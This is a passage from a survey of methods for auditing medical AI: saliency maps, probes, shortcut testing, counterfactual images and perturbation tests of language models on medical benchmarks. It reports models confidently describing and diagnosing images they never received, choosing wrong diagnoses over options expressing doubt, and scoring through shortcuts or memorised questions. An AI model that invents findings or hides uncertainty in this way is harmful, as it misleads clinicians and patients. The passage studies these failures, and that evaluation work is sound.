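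A saliency map may reflect the image more than the model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) describes two tests for this. The first replaces a neural network's learned weights with random ones, in all the layers or one at a time, and compares the maps before and after. A simple model, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, shows why the map should change: its gradient is (w₁, w₂), so changing the weights changes the explanation. The second test compares the maps from a normally trained model with those from a model trained on shuffled labels. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps did not depend on what the model had learned.

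*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes part of this. In its experiments, Guided Backpropagation passed when the images contained two objects, only one of which determined the label. Whether a method passes therefore depends on the images used to test it. Even then, passing shows only that the map is related to the model in some way.

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) compared seven saliency methods with radiologists. Two radiologists outlined the signs of ten conditions on chest X-rays, and another three did the same to provide a human benchmark. Grad-CAM was generally the best method. The hottest point on its heatmap fell inside the correct outline 29.4% less often than the point chosen by the benchmark radiologists, and its overlap with the outline was 26.6% worse. Overlap varied widely by condition.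 It was 76.2% worse than the benchmark for lung lesions but 56.1% better for consolidation, an area of lung filled with fluid or other material. For support devices such as tubes, the model had an AUC of 0.969, but the hottest point was on the device only 35.7% of the time.

Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell whether the model or the saliency method was responsible when a saliency map disagreed with radiologists. If a model relies on a shortcut such as the edge of the film, an accurate map should highlight the edge and miss the disease. Agreement with radiologists therefore measures whether a map is useful for locating disease, not whether it shows what the model used.

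Researchers need a model whose shortcut they already know to test a map's accuracy. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, built such models from X-rays of hands and knees and from pictures of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They then tested each model by adding the same mark to new images that it had put in other classes. They classed a model as relying on the mark if more than 85% of these images switched to the marked class, and as normal if fewer than 10% did.

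When the image contained the tag, maps from the tag-reliant models highlighted it. For the hand X-rays, the four gradient-based methods scored 0.65 to 0.81 for similarity to the ideal map, where 1 is a perfect match. But maps from normal models, which ignored the tag, still scored 0.46 to 0.61, so a tester who sees a bright tag on the map can't safely conclude that the model uses it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

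The team also considered a tester who does not know about the tag and looks only at images without it. They compared the tag-reliant model's maps with those of a normal model and concluded that the maps would not reveal the problem. The scores don't fully support this conclusion, because three of the four methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39 on the hand X-rays. The team counts that as weak similarity, so the maps did differ. But in practice, a tester has no normal model for comparison and wouldn't know which map came from the tag-reliant model.

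The same study asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to rate how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. When the classifier relied on a planted mark, participants who had not been warned about such marks gave it a median of 4 out of 5 without an explanation and 3 with any kind of explanation, which is lower but not a clear rejection. Among those who had been warned, only users of a method called TCAV clearly rejected the classifier, with a median of 2. TCAV measures how strongly a model's output depends on a concept that the user has defined, so someone has to think of the concept first. An earlier user study, *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), had a similar outcome with bird and dog pictures, but neither study tested radiologists judging X-rays.

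Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, reached a more favourable conclusion about SHAP, which Adebayo and colleagues had not tested. They trained models to detect an enlarged heart and added one of three marks (a hospital tag, bright vertical lines or a slanted dark area) to between 0 and 100% of the positive images. The test images had the same marks in the same proportions, so the AUC rose with the share of positive images marked, approaching 1 when all of them were. The team measured how much of the mark fell within the top 10% of highlighted pixels. SHAP did extremely well with the tag but struggled with the lines, and gradient-based methods did poorly. Guided Backpropagation scored about the same whether or not the model relied on the mark.

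Sun and colleagues recommend SHAP for checking existing models, but their scoring program had the mark's location, which a person looking at the map would not have. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), written partly in response to Adebayo and colleagues, offers a way to reconcile the two sets of results. It reports that explanations often contain substantial information about a model's reliance on a planted artefact, but in a form that people can't see.

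### Probing the model's internal representation

Some cues are not visible in any one place on the image. A tester can look for these in the network's embedding of the image. The tester freezes the network, collects embeddings for patients whose sex, race, age or scanner is on record, and trains a simple model, called a probe, to predict one of these attributes from the embedding. If the probe predicts the attribute better than chance, the network has encoded it.

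Brown and colleagues used probes to test whether three chest X-ray models had encoded patients' ages. The probes estimated age with errors of 11.3 to 11.9 years, compared with a mean error of 13.6 years from guessing the average age for every patient and 6.4 years for a network trained specifically to estimate age. The models had therefore encoded some information about age, although nobody had trained them to.

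A simple probe can miss information encoded in a more complicated form. In the ShortKit-ML audit, Cajas and colleagues found that probes easily detected sex in chest X-ray embeddings but not race, which other methods flagged. They concluded that a tester who used only simple probes could wrongly declare a model free of racial information. But the evidence that the embeddings encode race is fairly weak. Besides the three methods that always raise false alarms, another that often flagged the clinical data also raised false alarms on the largest artificial embeddings. The team had also reduced race to white and non-white in one of the two collections.

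Even a perfect probe does not show that the model uses the attribute. The final layer of a typical network combines the numbers in the embedding using learned weights, and it can give almost no weight to the combination that reveals a patient's age. Brown and colleagues showed the difference between encoding age and using it by training models on two versions of the same X-ray data. In one version, patients with and without effusion had similar ages, and in the other, patients with effusion were about 11 years older on average. They then compared models from each group that encoded age about equally well, with probe errors of 8.5 to 9.5 years. Performance varied by 1.6% per decade of age in the models trained on balanced data and by 47% in those trained on biased data.

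### Shortcut testing

Shortcut testing, which the same team developed, is an attempt to close that gap between encoding and use. It varies how strongly a model encodes an attribute and checks whether the model's fairness varies with it. For age, the procedure is:

1. Add a second output to the network, so that it predicts the patient's age as well as the disease.
2. During training, scale the corrections that the age output sends back to the shared layers. A positive factor makes those layers encode age more strongly, and a negative one removes information about age.
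3. Train many versions. Brown and colleagues used 25 factors and five random starts for each, which gave 125 models.
4. Measure each version's age encoding with a probe, along with its AUC and its performance gap across ages.
5. Discard the versions that perform too badly to be useful, and check whether stronger encoding goes with a larger gap.

If changing the model's encoding of age consistently changes the gap, the model's use of age is probably contributing to it. If the encoding is incidental, changing it should make no consistent difference.

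In the original effusion data, patients with the condition were about three years older on average, and the rank correlation between age encoding and the gap was 0.22. The correlation rose to 0.67 in the deliberately biased data and was not statistically significant in the balanced data. The biased models were much less fair than the original ones but had a slightly higher average AUC (0.901 against 0.882), so a developer choosing between them on AUC would have picked the models with the stronger shortcut. In a separate test for an enlarged heart, the correlation between race encoding and unfairness was 0.47, and some of the retrained models were fairer with no loss of accuracy.

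For acne, by contrast, the correlation was 0.18 and not statistically significant (p = 0.07), even though acne patients were 18.6 years younger on average than the others, the model encoded age strongly, and its performance was very uneven. Brown and colleagues concluded that shortcut learning did not appear to be the cause of the uneven performance. That is reasonable, but 0.18 isn't far from the 0.22 that counted as a shortcut in the effusion data, so the test seems better at identifying strong shortcuts than at ruling out weak ones.

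The method also requires records of the attribute and the ability to retrain the model, so an outside tester can't apply it to a finished commercial product. It evaluates the training process more than the specific trained model a hospital will use, and it doesn't measure the size of the shortcut's effect. Its results also depend on which performance gap testers choose. For example, comparing performance across ages would not reveal a shortcut that harms patients of all ages equally.

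### Generated images that change the model's answer

A counterfactual image is an altered version of a real one that makes the model give a different answer. If the tester changes nothing but the relevant features, the differences between the images show what the model responds to. In *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues used such images to test five programs that distinguish melanoma from harmless look-alikes. Two were smartphone apps. The others were ModelDerm, an academic classifier; DeepDerm, a reproduction of another well-known one; and a program modelled on the winner of a 2020 competition.

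In the preprint *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, the team trained a second AI model for each program to redraw a photograph so that the program would rate it as more benign or more malignant. They penalised changes that did not affect the program's output, to discourage irrelevant differences between the images, and discarded failed or distorted images. Two dermatologists then independently examined the remaining pairs, without knowing which version the program rated as more malignant, and described the differences in their own words. The features they mentioned most often across thousands of images indicated which cues each program used.

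| Cue | Effect on the programs | Medical standing |
|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | Usually towards melanoma | Dermatologists use it |
| Irregular pigment network | Influenced three programs on close-up images taken with a dermatoscope | Dermatologists use it |
| More colours in the lesion | Usually towards melanoma | Dermatologists use it |
| Brown spots on surrounding skin | Direction depended on the program | May reflect age or sun exposure, but not in diagnostic guidelines |
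| Hair on surrounding skin | Usually towards benign on dermatoscope images | May hint at the part of the body |
| Darker surrounding skin | Towards melanoma on ordinary photographs | Could reflect lighting or skin tone, both worrying |
| Pink tint across the image | Direction depended on the program | Almost certainly an effect of lighting or camera settings |

The dermatologists noted a darker lesion in most of the pairs, so the programs were using medical evidence, but they combined it with cues that no dermatologist would endorse. ModelDerm rated darker lesions as less suspicious on dermatoscope images, a type of image absent from its training data.

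The team confirmed one of the doubtful cues directly by digitally changing the colour of 20,260 images. When the images were made pinker, DeepDerm rated them as more benign and Scanoma, one of the smartphone apps, rated them as more malignant, as the counterfactuals had suggested. The team could not run the same check on most other cues because no reliable tool can, for example, add an irregular pigment network to a lesion without changing anything else.

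Scanoma agreed most closely with the dermatologists about cues, as measured by which image in a pair looked more malignant, but other programs were more accurate.

Counterfactuals can show cues that overlap or spread over the whole image, which a saliency map would tend to miss. But the dermatologists could report only the cues they could see and describe. How often they mentioned a cue is also a poor measure of its influence, since a subtle change might have a large effect on the output. Some changes in the redrawn images were ambiguous, and DeGrave and colleagues could not tell whether darker surrounding skin represented skin tone or poor lighting. They also needed the programs' internal weights, which the developers of several other prominent models declined to provide.

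### Models whose cues testers can read directly

With all these methods, testers try to infer which cues a model uses when it was not designed to reveal them. Developers can instead build a model that is designed to reveal its cues, like the pneumonia model of Caruana and colleagues.

Images are harder, because a single pixel has no medical meaning. Attri-Net, one attempted solution, produces a map for each disease showing how the image would have to change to look healthy or diseased. It then calculates the diagnoses from simple weighted sums of the maps. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, it had about the same AUC as a standard network and was the best overall at revealing the planted marks. It was also the only method that showed the bright lines in a form people could understand.

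Attri-Net also provides one summary image per disease for the whole model. *Attri-Net* (2024) describes a version trained on X-rays after researchers had added the text "CXR-ROOM1" to those showing enlarged hearts. The text was clearly legible in the summary image for that condition. It also appeared faintly in the one for fluid in the lungs, which often accompanies an enlarged heart, although the researchers had not added the text because of the fluid. A tester who didn't know about the text could have spotted it in both images.

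Testers who can see which cue a model uses still need outside knowledge to interpret it. They needed medical knowledge to recognise that the asthma rule was absurd, and knowledge of hospital practice to explain it. If a readable model relied on the hour of a blood test, testers could see that it used the hour, but they couldn't tell from the model alone that the hour reflected a doctor's concern.

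### Which methods can find a shortcut that nobody suspected?

| Method | What the tester needs | Can it find an unsuspected shortcut? |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | An outline of the medically relevant area | Yes, if the cue is outside the outline, but it does not identify the cue |
| Subgroup scores | A label for the cue on every test case | No |
| Saliency maps | Test images and, for most methods, the model's weights | Sometimes, if the cue is visible and confined to one place |
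| Probing | The embedding and a label for the attribute | No |
| Shortcut testing | A label for the attribute and the ability to retrain | No |
| Counterfactual images | The model's weights, a second AI model and expert readers | Yes, if the experts can see and describe the cue |
| Interpretable models | A model designed to be readable | Yes, if a reader recognises the cue as suspicious |

The methods that can discover a shortcut mostly depend on someone noticing it, so they work best for tags, ink and other visible cues. Sourget and colleagues found that SHAP made it easy to spot a pacemaker being used as a cue for an enlarged heart. But on images without lungs, SHAP highlighted areas near the edge for no apparent reason, and the researchers thought it might miss noise from a particular scanner. Probing, subgroup scores and shortcut testing can detect such invisible cues, but only if the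 hospital has recorded which scanner was used and someone thinks to check it.

Automatic searches may help testers find the cues a model uses. Cajas and colleagues describe programs such as GEORGE and Domino, which group similar embeddings to find kinds of patients on whom a model often fails. A person still has to work out what the patients in a group have in common.

Once testers suspect that a model uses a particular cue, they can run a perturbation test, which changes one part of the input and checks whether the output responds as it should. In *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (2024), a search method called BEE found that a classifier of written X-ray notes linked the phrase "chest examination" with normal results, probably because notes on healthy patients often say that the examination showed nothing wrong. The researchers added the phrase to every note, which should have made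 no difference, but the classifier's sensitivity to abnormal notes fell by 2.2%. The classifier also labelled as normal a sentence stating that the chest examination had found signs of disease.

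## Do language models answer medical questions from the evidence in the case?

Testers can also run perturbation tests on language models, many of which now accept images as well as text. Most of these tests use exam questions, which a model can answer correctly without using the patient's case. The wrong options may be implausible enough to give the answer away, or the model may have seen the question during training.

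To find out whether a model uses the evidence in a case, testers can remove something the answer depends on, such as a scan. A model that was using the scan should then do much worse or decline to answer. Testers can also change only the format, for instance by shuffling the options, which should leave the answer the same. Or they can keep the format and change a medical fact so that a different diagnosis becomes correct, and the model's answer should change too. A weakness of all these tests is that the edit may also make the question harder.

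### Removing the image

In tests first released in 2025, Microsoft researchers made a series of such changes to image-based questions from the medical journals JAMA and the New England Journal of Medicine (NEJM), and tested several leading models on them. When they removed the images, GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 86.6% to 82.9% on 1,141 JAMA questions, and from 80.9% to 67.6% on 743 NEJM questions.

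The small drop on the JAMA questions isn't necessarily a fault, because clinicians who rated the benchmarks for the same project judged that most of those questions could be answered from the text. The researchers therefore hand-picked 175 NEJM questions that did require the image. Each had five options, so guessing would score 20%. GPT-5 scored 66.3% with the images and 37.7% without them. Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 also scored between 37% and 38% without them. GPT-4o, an older model, usually refused to answer when the image was missing. This was the most sensible response of any model in the test, but it gave GPT-4o the lowest score, 3.4%.

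GPT-5 answered 116 questions correctly with the images and 66 without them. Guessing would have got about 35 right, so nearly two-fifths of GPT-5's advantage over guessing remained without the images.

Some of the models' success without the images could be legitimate. If a question describes an elderly smoker who is coughing up blood, lung cancer is a good guess before anyone looks at the X-ray. A doctor would make the same guess, and would probably also score above 20% on these questions without the images. The researchers meant to exclude questions that could be answered from the text alone, but the text can make one answer more likely without determining it. The most useful comparison would be with the scores of doctors who answered the same 175 questions without the images.

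The researchers also combined their tests into a single robustness score, which is inconsistent about missing images. A model loses marks on one part of the score if its accuracy on the journal questions falls when the images are removed, and on another part if it stays above chance without the images on questions that need them. A model that relied on the images as it should would lose marks on the first part.

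### Descriptions of images that nobody supplied

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models confidently describe visual details of an image they haven't received. It used questions about images in 20 categories, including medical ones, but left out the images. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, did this more than 60% of the time on average. When the prompts included extra instructions of the kind testers often add, most models did it 90 to 100% of the time. Some newer versions did it more often than the versions they replaced.

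The team asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose a brain scan, chest X-ray, heart tracing, tissue slide and skin photograph without providing any of the images, and made each request 200 times. "Normal" was among the most common answers, but the model reported diseases more often overall, including heart attacks and melanoma. If a patient's photograph fails to upload, a model that behaves like this could report a cancer.

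Asadi and colleagues then ran four models on six benchmarks, three of them medical, with and without the images. On average the models kept 70 to 80% of their accuracy without the images, and the medical benchmarks were among those where they kept the most. These percentages somewhat overstate how well the models can do without the images, because they include answers a model would get right by guessing. By the same calculation, GPT-5 would have kept 57% of its accuracy on the Microsoft team's 175 questions, and guessing alone would account for more than half of that.

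Researchers trained a small language model that can't process images on the public questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, leaving out the X-rays. On the benchmark's held-out test questions, it beat every leading model they compared it with, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The underlying model came out a year before the benchmark, so it is unlikely to have memorised the test questions. Many of the answers must be predictable from the wording of the questions.

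But like Sourget and colleagues' models trained on X-rays without lungs, this model shows only that a shortcut exists, not that ordinary models use it. Ordinary models' scores without images are better evidence of whether they do, but they show only what a model uses when it has no image.

*Mirage Probes* (2026) tries to detect the problem when the image is present by comparing a model's answers with and without it. If the two answers use nearly the same words, the method counts the answer given with the image as a mirage too. This will produce some false alarms, because when an X-ray shows exactly what the question suggests, a model could write the same sentence whether or not it used the image.

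Other researchers have tried to stop the behaviour. In an example from *Detect Before You Leap* (2026), a model reported the same large pituitary mass when shown an unrelated picture and when shown a blank one. Withholding the 30% of answers in which the paper's detection system had least confidence removed more than half of the remaining mirages. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) describes training models to refuse when the image is blank or wrong. The errors that remained were concentrated where the wrong image looked much like a valid one. This is worrying because a hospital is more likely to attach another patient's chest X-ray than a blank image.

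### Changing the answer options

The Microsoft researchers also kept the questions the same and changed the answer options. They shuffled the options, replaced one wrong option with "unknown", or replaced one to four wrong options with other plausible ones. The table gives the percentage of the 175 questions that two of the models each answered correctly.

| Options | GPT-5, no image | GPT-5, with image | Gemini 2.5 Pro, no image | Gemini 2.5 Pro, with image |
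|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 37.7 | 66.3 | 37.1 | 67.4 |
| Shuffled | 32.0 | 70.9 | 33.1 | 70.3 |
| One wrong option now "unknown" | 42.9 | 71.7 | 45.7 | 69.7 |
| One wrong option replaced | 33.1 | 69.7 | 38.9 | 72.0 |
| Two replaced | 29.2 | 73.7 | 35.4 | 73.7 |
| Three replaced | 24.3 | 86.3 | 26.9 | 82.3 |
| All four replaced | 20.0 | 90.9 | 17.1 | 92.6 |

The researchers took the drop after shuffling as a sign that the models had been using the position of the options. Without the image, GPT-5 got ten fewer questions right after the shuffle, but with the image it got eight more right, so chance could explain much of the drop. A third model, o4-mini, had the same score without the image before and after the shuffle.

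They also suggested that the "unknown" result reflected a habit of eliminating options by pattern. A simpler explanation is that a model that ignores "unknown" has four options left to guess from, which raises its chance of being right from 20% to 25%. GPT-5's score rose by about the same amount. It does seem wrong that GPT-5 and Gemini picked the listed diagnosis more often than before, since "unknown" was arguably the best answer when there was no image.

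The most informative result is in the last row, where all four wrong options were replaced. Both models fell to about chance without the image, so their earlier advantage had depended on the original wrong options. The drop is also evidence against the simplest kind of memorising, since a model that remembered the answer to a question should still find it among new options. But with the image, accuracy rose above 90%, which means the new options were much easier to rule out by looking. The replacement changed the difficulty of the questions as well as their format, so it's hard to say how much of the original advantage came from clues that a doctor would reject.

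In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 questions from MedQA, a benchmark based on the US medical licensing exam, and replaced the correct answer to each with "None of the other answers". A clinician checked the altered questions, and the team kept 68 for which this was now the right choice. They told every model to reason step by step.

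| Model | Correct, original questions (of 68) | Correct, changed questions (of 68) | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 | 57 | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 65 | 54 | 16.2 |
| GPT-4o | 60 | 42 | 26.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63 | 40 | 33.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 58 | 33 | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55 | 29 | 38.2 |

The paper numbers three of these models differently in its text and its table. The names here follow the text, which matches the drops reported for GPT-4o and Claude in PsyPost's *Top AI models fail spectacularly when faced with slightly altered medical questions*.

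Bedi and colleagues argued that a model that reasons should do equally well on both versions, because the clinical reasoning is the same. I don't think that follows, because on the original question a test-taker only has to find the best of the options.

To answer the changed question, the test-taker has to be sure that every option is wrong, including the second-best one, which may be a defensible choice for the patient. People may find that harder too, and the study didn't include a comparison group of doctors.

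The two models that did best, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, are reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Their smaller drops in accuracy could mean that the changed questions take more work to answer, or that the other models were matching familiar questions to familiar answers. With only 68 questions, we can't tell which explanation is right.

*CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to 17 models and three benchmarks, and varied the wording of the replacement. On difficult cases from JAMA with three wrong options, GPT-5.2 chose "None of the above" about 50% of the time when that option was correct, compared with 30% for GPT-4o. GPT-5.2 chose the same option only 25% of the time when it read "I don't know", the rate expected from random guessing, and 20% of the time when it read "I need assistance".

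The medical content was identical in all these versions, so the wording of one option strongly affected whether GPT-5.2 picked a wrong diagnosis. But the wordings differ slightly in meaning, and "I don't know" is an odd answer from a model that has ruled out all three diagnoses. The result is still a safety concern, because GPT-5.2 mostly chose a wrong diagnosis over an option that expressed doubt.

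Guo and colleagues also found that the gap between models' accuracy at picking a correct answer and at rejecting a set of wrong ones tends to widen as models get larger. This is partly because the smallest models score close to chance even when the correct answer is present, which leaves little room for their accuracy to drop.

### Changing the medical facts

If a model uses the evidence, changing the evidence should change its answer. The Microsoft researchers tested this by swapping the image in NEJM questions for one that supported a different option and leaving the text unchanged. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5% and o3's from 76.7% to 52.5%. GPT-4o's rose slightly, from 36.7% to 41.7%.

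The researchers concluded that the models relied more on learned links between images and answers than on understanding the image. But GPT-5's 51.7% is far above the 20% expected from guessing, so it often did follow the new image. The swap may also have created contradictory cases, where the text fits the original diagnosis but the image shows something else. A careful doctor might hesitate over those cases too.

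Matched case pairs avoid some of this, because their writers edit the case to fit the new diagnosis. In *MedEinst*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built 5,383 pairs covering 49 diseases. They started from a public collection of structured patient records, had a language model rewrite each one as a story, and then replaced the findings that distinguished the correct diagnosis from its closest alternative. They counted a model as trapped if it diagnosed the original case correctly but gave the same diagnosis for the changed one.

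GPT-5 diagnosed 54.3% of the original cases correctly. In the pairs where it did, it repeated the old diagnosis 51.9% of the time, switched to the correct new one about 29% of the time, and gave a third answer in the rest. Gemini 2.5 Pro was trapped, meaning it repeated the outdated diagnosis, 60.9% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trapped 43.0% of the time. These are bad results on a fairly strict measure, since giving a third answer doesn't count as being trapped.

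However, Chen and colleagues deliberately chose unusually close cases, in which the correct diagnosis and its rival had almost the same estimated probability. This helps explain why GPT-5 got barely half of the originals right. Still, four physicians approved 96.1% of a sample of 1,500 pairs. A pair also entered the benchmark only if at least two of three judge models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1) agreed that the changed case pointed to its new diagnosis. So these models could often recognise the new diagnosis when someone proposed it, but failed to reach it themselves.

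*MamaBench* (Adewuyi, Sotome and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 217 pairs of cases about the health of mothers and children. Three clinicians wrote every case in the voice of a patient or parent, such as a mother whose ten-day-old baby is refusing to eat. They then changed as few details as possible to make a different diagnosis correct, for example by making a symptom more severe or changing when it began. Claude Opus 4.5 graded the answers.

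Their trap rate is defined more loosely than the one in *MedEinst*. It is the percentage of pairs in which the model gets the changed case wrong in any way, counting only pairs whose original case it got right. The table shows this rate next to each model's error rate on the original cases.

| Model | Wrong on original case | Wrong on changed case after a correct original (trap rate) | Both cases right |
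|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 45.2% | 50.4% | 27.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.0% | 40.0% | 45.6% |
| Nemotron 120B | 27.6% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.6% | 25.6% | 57.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.0% | 25.8% | 60.8% |

Adewuyi and colleagues describe the trap rate as a measure of fixation, in which a model keeps its first diagnosis although the facts have changed. But any model that makes mistakes will have a trap rate above zero, whether or not it fixates. GPT-5.4 failed 22.6% of the original cases, which had no trap, and 25.6% of the changed ones. If its errors were random and both kinds of case were equally hard, it would have got both cases right in about 60% of pairs. It did so in 57.6%. Kimi K2.5 is a better candidate for fixation, because its error rate was 16 points higher on the changed cases.

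The paper's detailed counts for GPT-4o, which the team had connected to a system for looking up medical references, support the same conclusion. GPT-4o failed the changed case in 60 of 167 pairs (36%) when it got the original right, and in 18 of 50 (36%) when it got the original wrong. If fixation were the main problem, failures should have been more common after a correct original. Difficulty could still be masking some fixation, since a model that finds a topic hard will tend to fail both cases, but the trap rate alone can't show whether it is. Counting how often the model repeated the old diagnosis, as Chen and colleagues did, would be a better test.

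Results from the two benchmarks also differ on whether stronger models are more easily trapped. Chen and colleagues think they are, because in *MedEinst* GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the most accurate unaided models on the original cases but had high trap rates. In *MamaBench*, the two most accurate models had the lowest trap rates. Even in *MedEinst*, GPT-5 got both cases right more often than any other unaided model.

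Removing evidence from a case can affect a model without changing its diagnosis. *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis* (2026) describes removing one type of evidence and measuring how much the model's preference for the correct diagnosis over its rivals drops. In one case of myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles, removing the mention of a relative with the same disease sharply reduced this preference in two models, but only one changed its diagnosis. A test of final answers alone would have missed the effect on the other model. The method also flagged skin findings in a case of lupus, where they are proper medical evidence.

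### Memorised questions

A benchmark is contaminated when a model's training data includes the test questions or close copies of them. MedQA has been public for years, and Gemini recently scored 97.4% on US licensing exam questions, according to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*. That score could come from knowledge of medicine, memory of the questions or both, and developers rarely publish enough about their training data for outsiders to check.

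There is some indirect evidence of memorisation. Asadi and colleagues found that naming a benchmark in the prompt significantly raised models' accuracy without images, which suggests that the models had learned something about that benchmark. Memorisation would also produce the drops that Bedi and colleagues measured, because a model that remembers the right answer to a question can't use it when that answer isn't among the options.

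Altering old questions is one way around the problem. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* tested 16 models on the original MedQA questions, then altered only the questions each model had answered correctly. This makes failures easy to count, but it selects for lucky guesses. A model that guessed right the first time may guess wrong the second, even if the alteration made no difference. Asking the same questions again unaltered would show how many failures to expect from luck.

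Writing new questions deals with contamination more directly. *MamaBench* uses cases that clinicians wrote from scratch, so Claude Sonnet 4.6 is unlikely to have scored 82% on the original cases by remembering the test. *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Prem, Kuppa and colleagues, 2026) goes further with a benchmark that can be regenerated whenever its questions may have leaked.

New questions can still be unlike medical practice. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a review of this kind of test, warns that the test data often differ from routine clinical records in structure and completeness. A doctor who uses a language model doesn't have five answer options to give it, and will usually type in an incomplete account and ask an open question. Of these tests, *MamaBench* comes closest to that kind of use. The newest models it covers,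 GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, have already been superseded. Both made fewer errors on the changed cases than the older GPT-4o, even though GPT-4o had medical references to consult.

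## How is a written clinical rationale scored, and do the graders agree?

When a doctor asks a language model an open question, the model usually gives an argument along with its answer. To grade these arguments, researchers have borrowed several methods that medical educators have long used to grade trainees' written reasoning. These methods all score the reasoning as written, not its faithfulness, which is whether it reflects how the model reached its answer.

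### Scoring a trainee's note

IDEA is a form for grading medical students' notes on newly admitted patients. It is named for four parts of a good note: an interpretive summary of the case, a differential diagnosis (a ranked list of possible causes), an explanation of the leading diagnosis, and an account of the alternatives. Schaye, Miller and colleagues (2021), in *Development of a Clinical Reasoning Documentation Assessment Tool*, revised the form because it did not describe what a note had to contain to earn each point. The revised version, R-IDEA, has the same four parts and is scored from 0 to 10, with 6 or more counting as high quality.

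Suppose a language model reads a patient's record and writes this invented rationale:

"A 64-year-old woman became suddenly short of breath two hours ago, ten days after a hip replacement. The most likely cause is a pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lung, because her oxygen level is low and her right calf is swollen. Pneumonia is less likely because she has no fever. A heart attack is also possible."

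| Part of R-IDEA | What earns points | What the rationale contains | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretive summary (0–4) | One point each for key risk factors, the main complaint, its time course, and a precise medical qualifier or unifying concept | Hip replacement, shortness of breath, two hours, but no unifying concept | 3 |
| Differential diagnosis (0–2) | Two points for an explicit list in an explicit order | Embolism first, then two less likely causes | 2 |
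| Explanation of the leading diagnosis (0–2) | One point for one objective finding, two for more | Low oxygen, swollen calf | 2 |
| Alternatives explained (0–2) | The same, for at least one alternative | Absence of fever | 1 |
| Total (0–10) | | | 8 |

Another grader might accept "sudden" as a precise qualifier and give the rationale 9. Either score would be good for a trainee. Schaye and colleagues graded 252 notes by residents and fellows. The notes averaged 5.75, and only 53% reached 6. The trainees did worst at explaining alternatives, averaging 0.49 out of 2 points.

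The graders in that study did not have the patients' full charts, so they scored whether a note contained reasoning, not whether the reasoning was accurate. If the model had made up the swelling in the woman's calf, the rationale would still score 8. Schaye and colleagues expected a supervisor to check accuracy as well, which is reasonable for a trainee whose supervisor knows the patient. But language models sometimes invent findings, and a tester who used R-IDEA alone would miss these errors.

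### Comparing changes of mind with an expert panel's

The script concordance test uses numerical ratings instead of written answers. Each question describes an uncertain case, suggests a diagnosis or a plan, and adds a new finding. The examinee rates the finding's effect on the suggestion from −2 to +2, where 0 means no effect. *Script Concordance Tests* (Fournier, Demeester and Charlin, 2008) describes the usual scoring method. A panel of 10 to 20 experienced doctors takes the same test, and the credit for each answer is the number of panel members who chose it divided by the number who chose the most popular answer.

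In one example, 15 panel members choose −2, two choose −1 and one chooses 0. An examinee who answers −2 gets full credit, −1 earns 2/15 (0.13), 0 earns 1/15 (0.07), and the positive answers earn nothing. Under the same rule, the panel members would average 0.85 on this question. Even experts would therefore fall well short of 100%, so a score of 65% doesn't mean what it would on an ordinary exam.

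McCoy and colleagues gave the test to ten language models in 2025. According to PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, they used 750 questions from ten datasets and compared the models with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending (senior) physicians. Of the models, all now outdated, OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 67.8%. GPT-4o scored 63.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 52.1%. Reasoning models matched or beat the students on several exams but did not reach the level of senior residents or attending physicians.

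Jiang and colleagues' main finding was that the models were overconfident. They chose −2 and +2 disproportionately often and underused the neutral answer, so they tended to treat weak or irrelevant findings as decisive. The researchers suggest that training a model to reason step by step may encourage it to commit too early. The scores give this idea mixed support. In *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, an earlier version of the study with four models, the reasoning model o1-preview did worse than GPT-4o, but o3, which scored highest in the later version, is also a reasoning model.

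Some of the extreme answers may come from the wording of the scale. Fournier and colleagues suggest labelling +2 "very likely" and 0 "neither likely nor unlikely". These labels describe how likely the diagnosis is after the finding, but the question is about how the finding changes that likelihood. A model that gave the diagnosis a high probability from the start might choose +2 after an irrelevant finding. *Assessment methods in medical specialist assessments in the DACH region* warns that the five-point scale can confuse even the expert panel, and cites Lineberry and colleagues' recommendation to use three points instead. But the doctors in McCoy and colleagues' comparison used the same kind of scale, so confusing labels can explain the gap only if they confuse models more than doctors.

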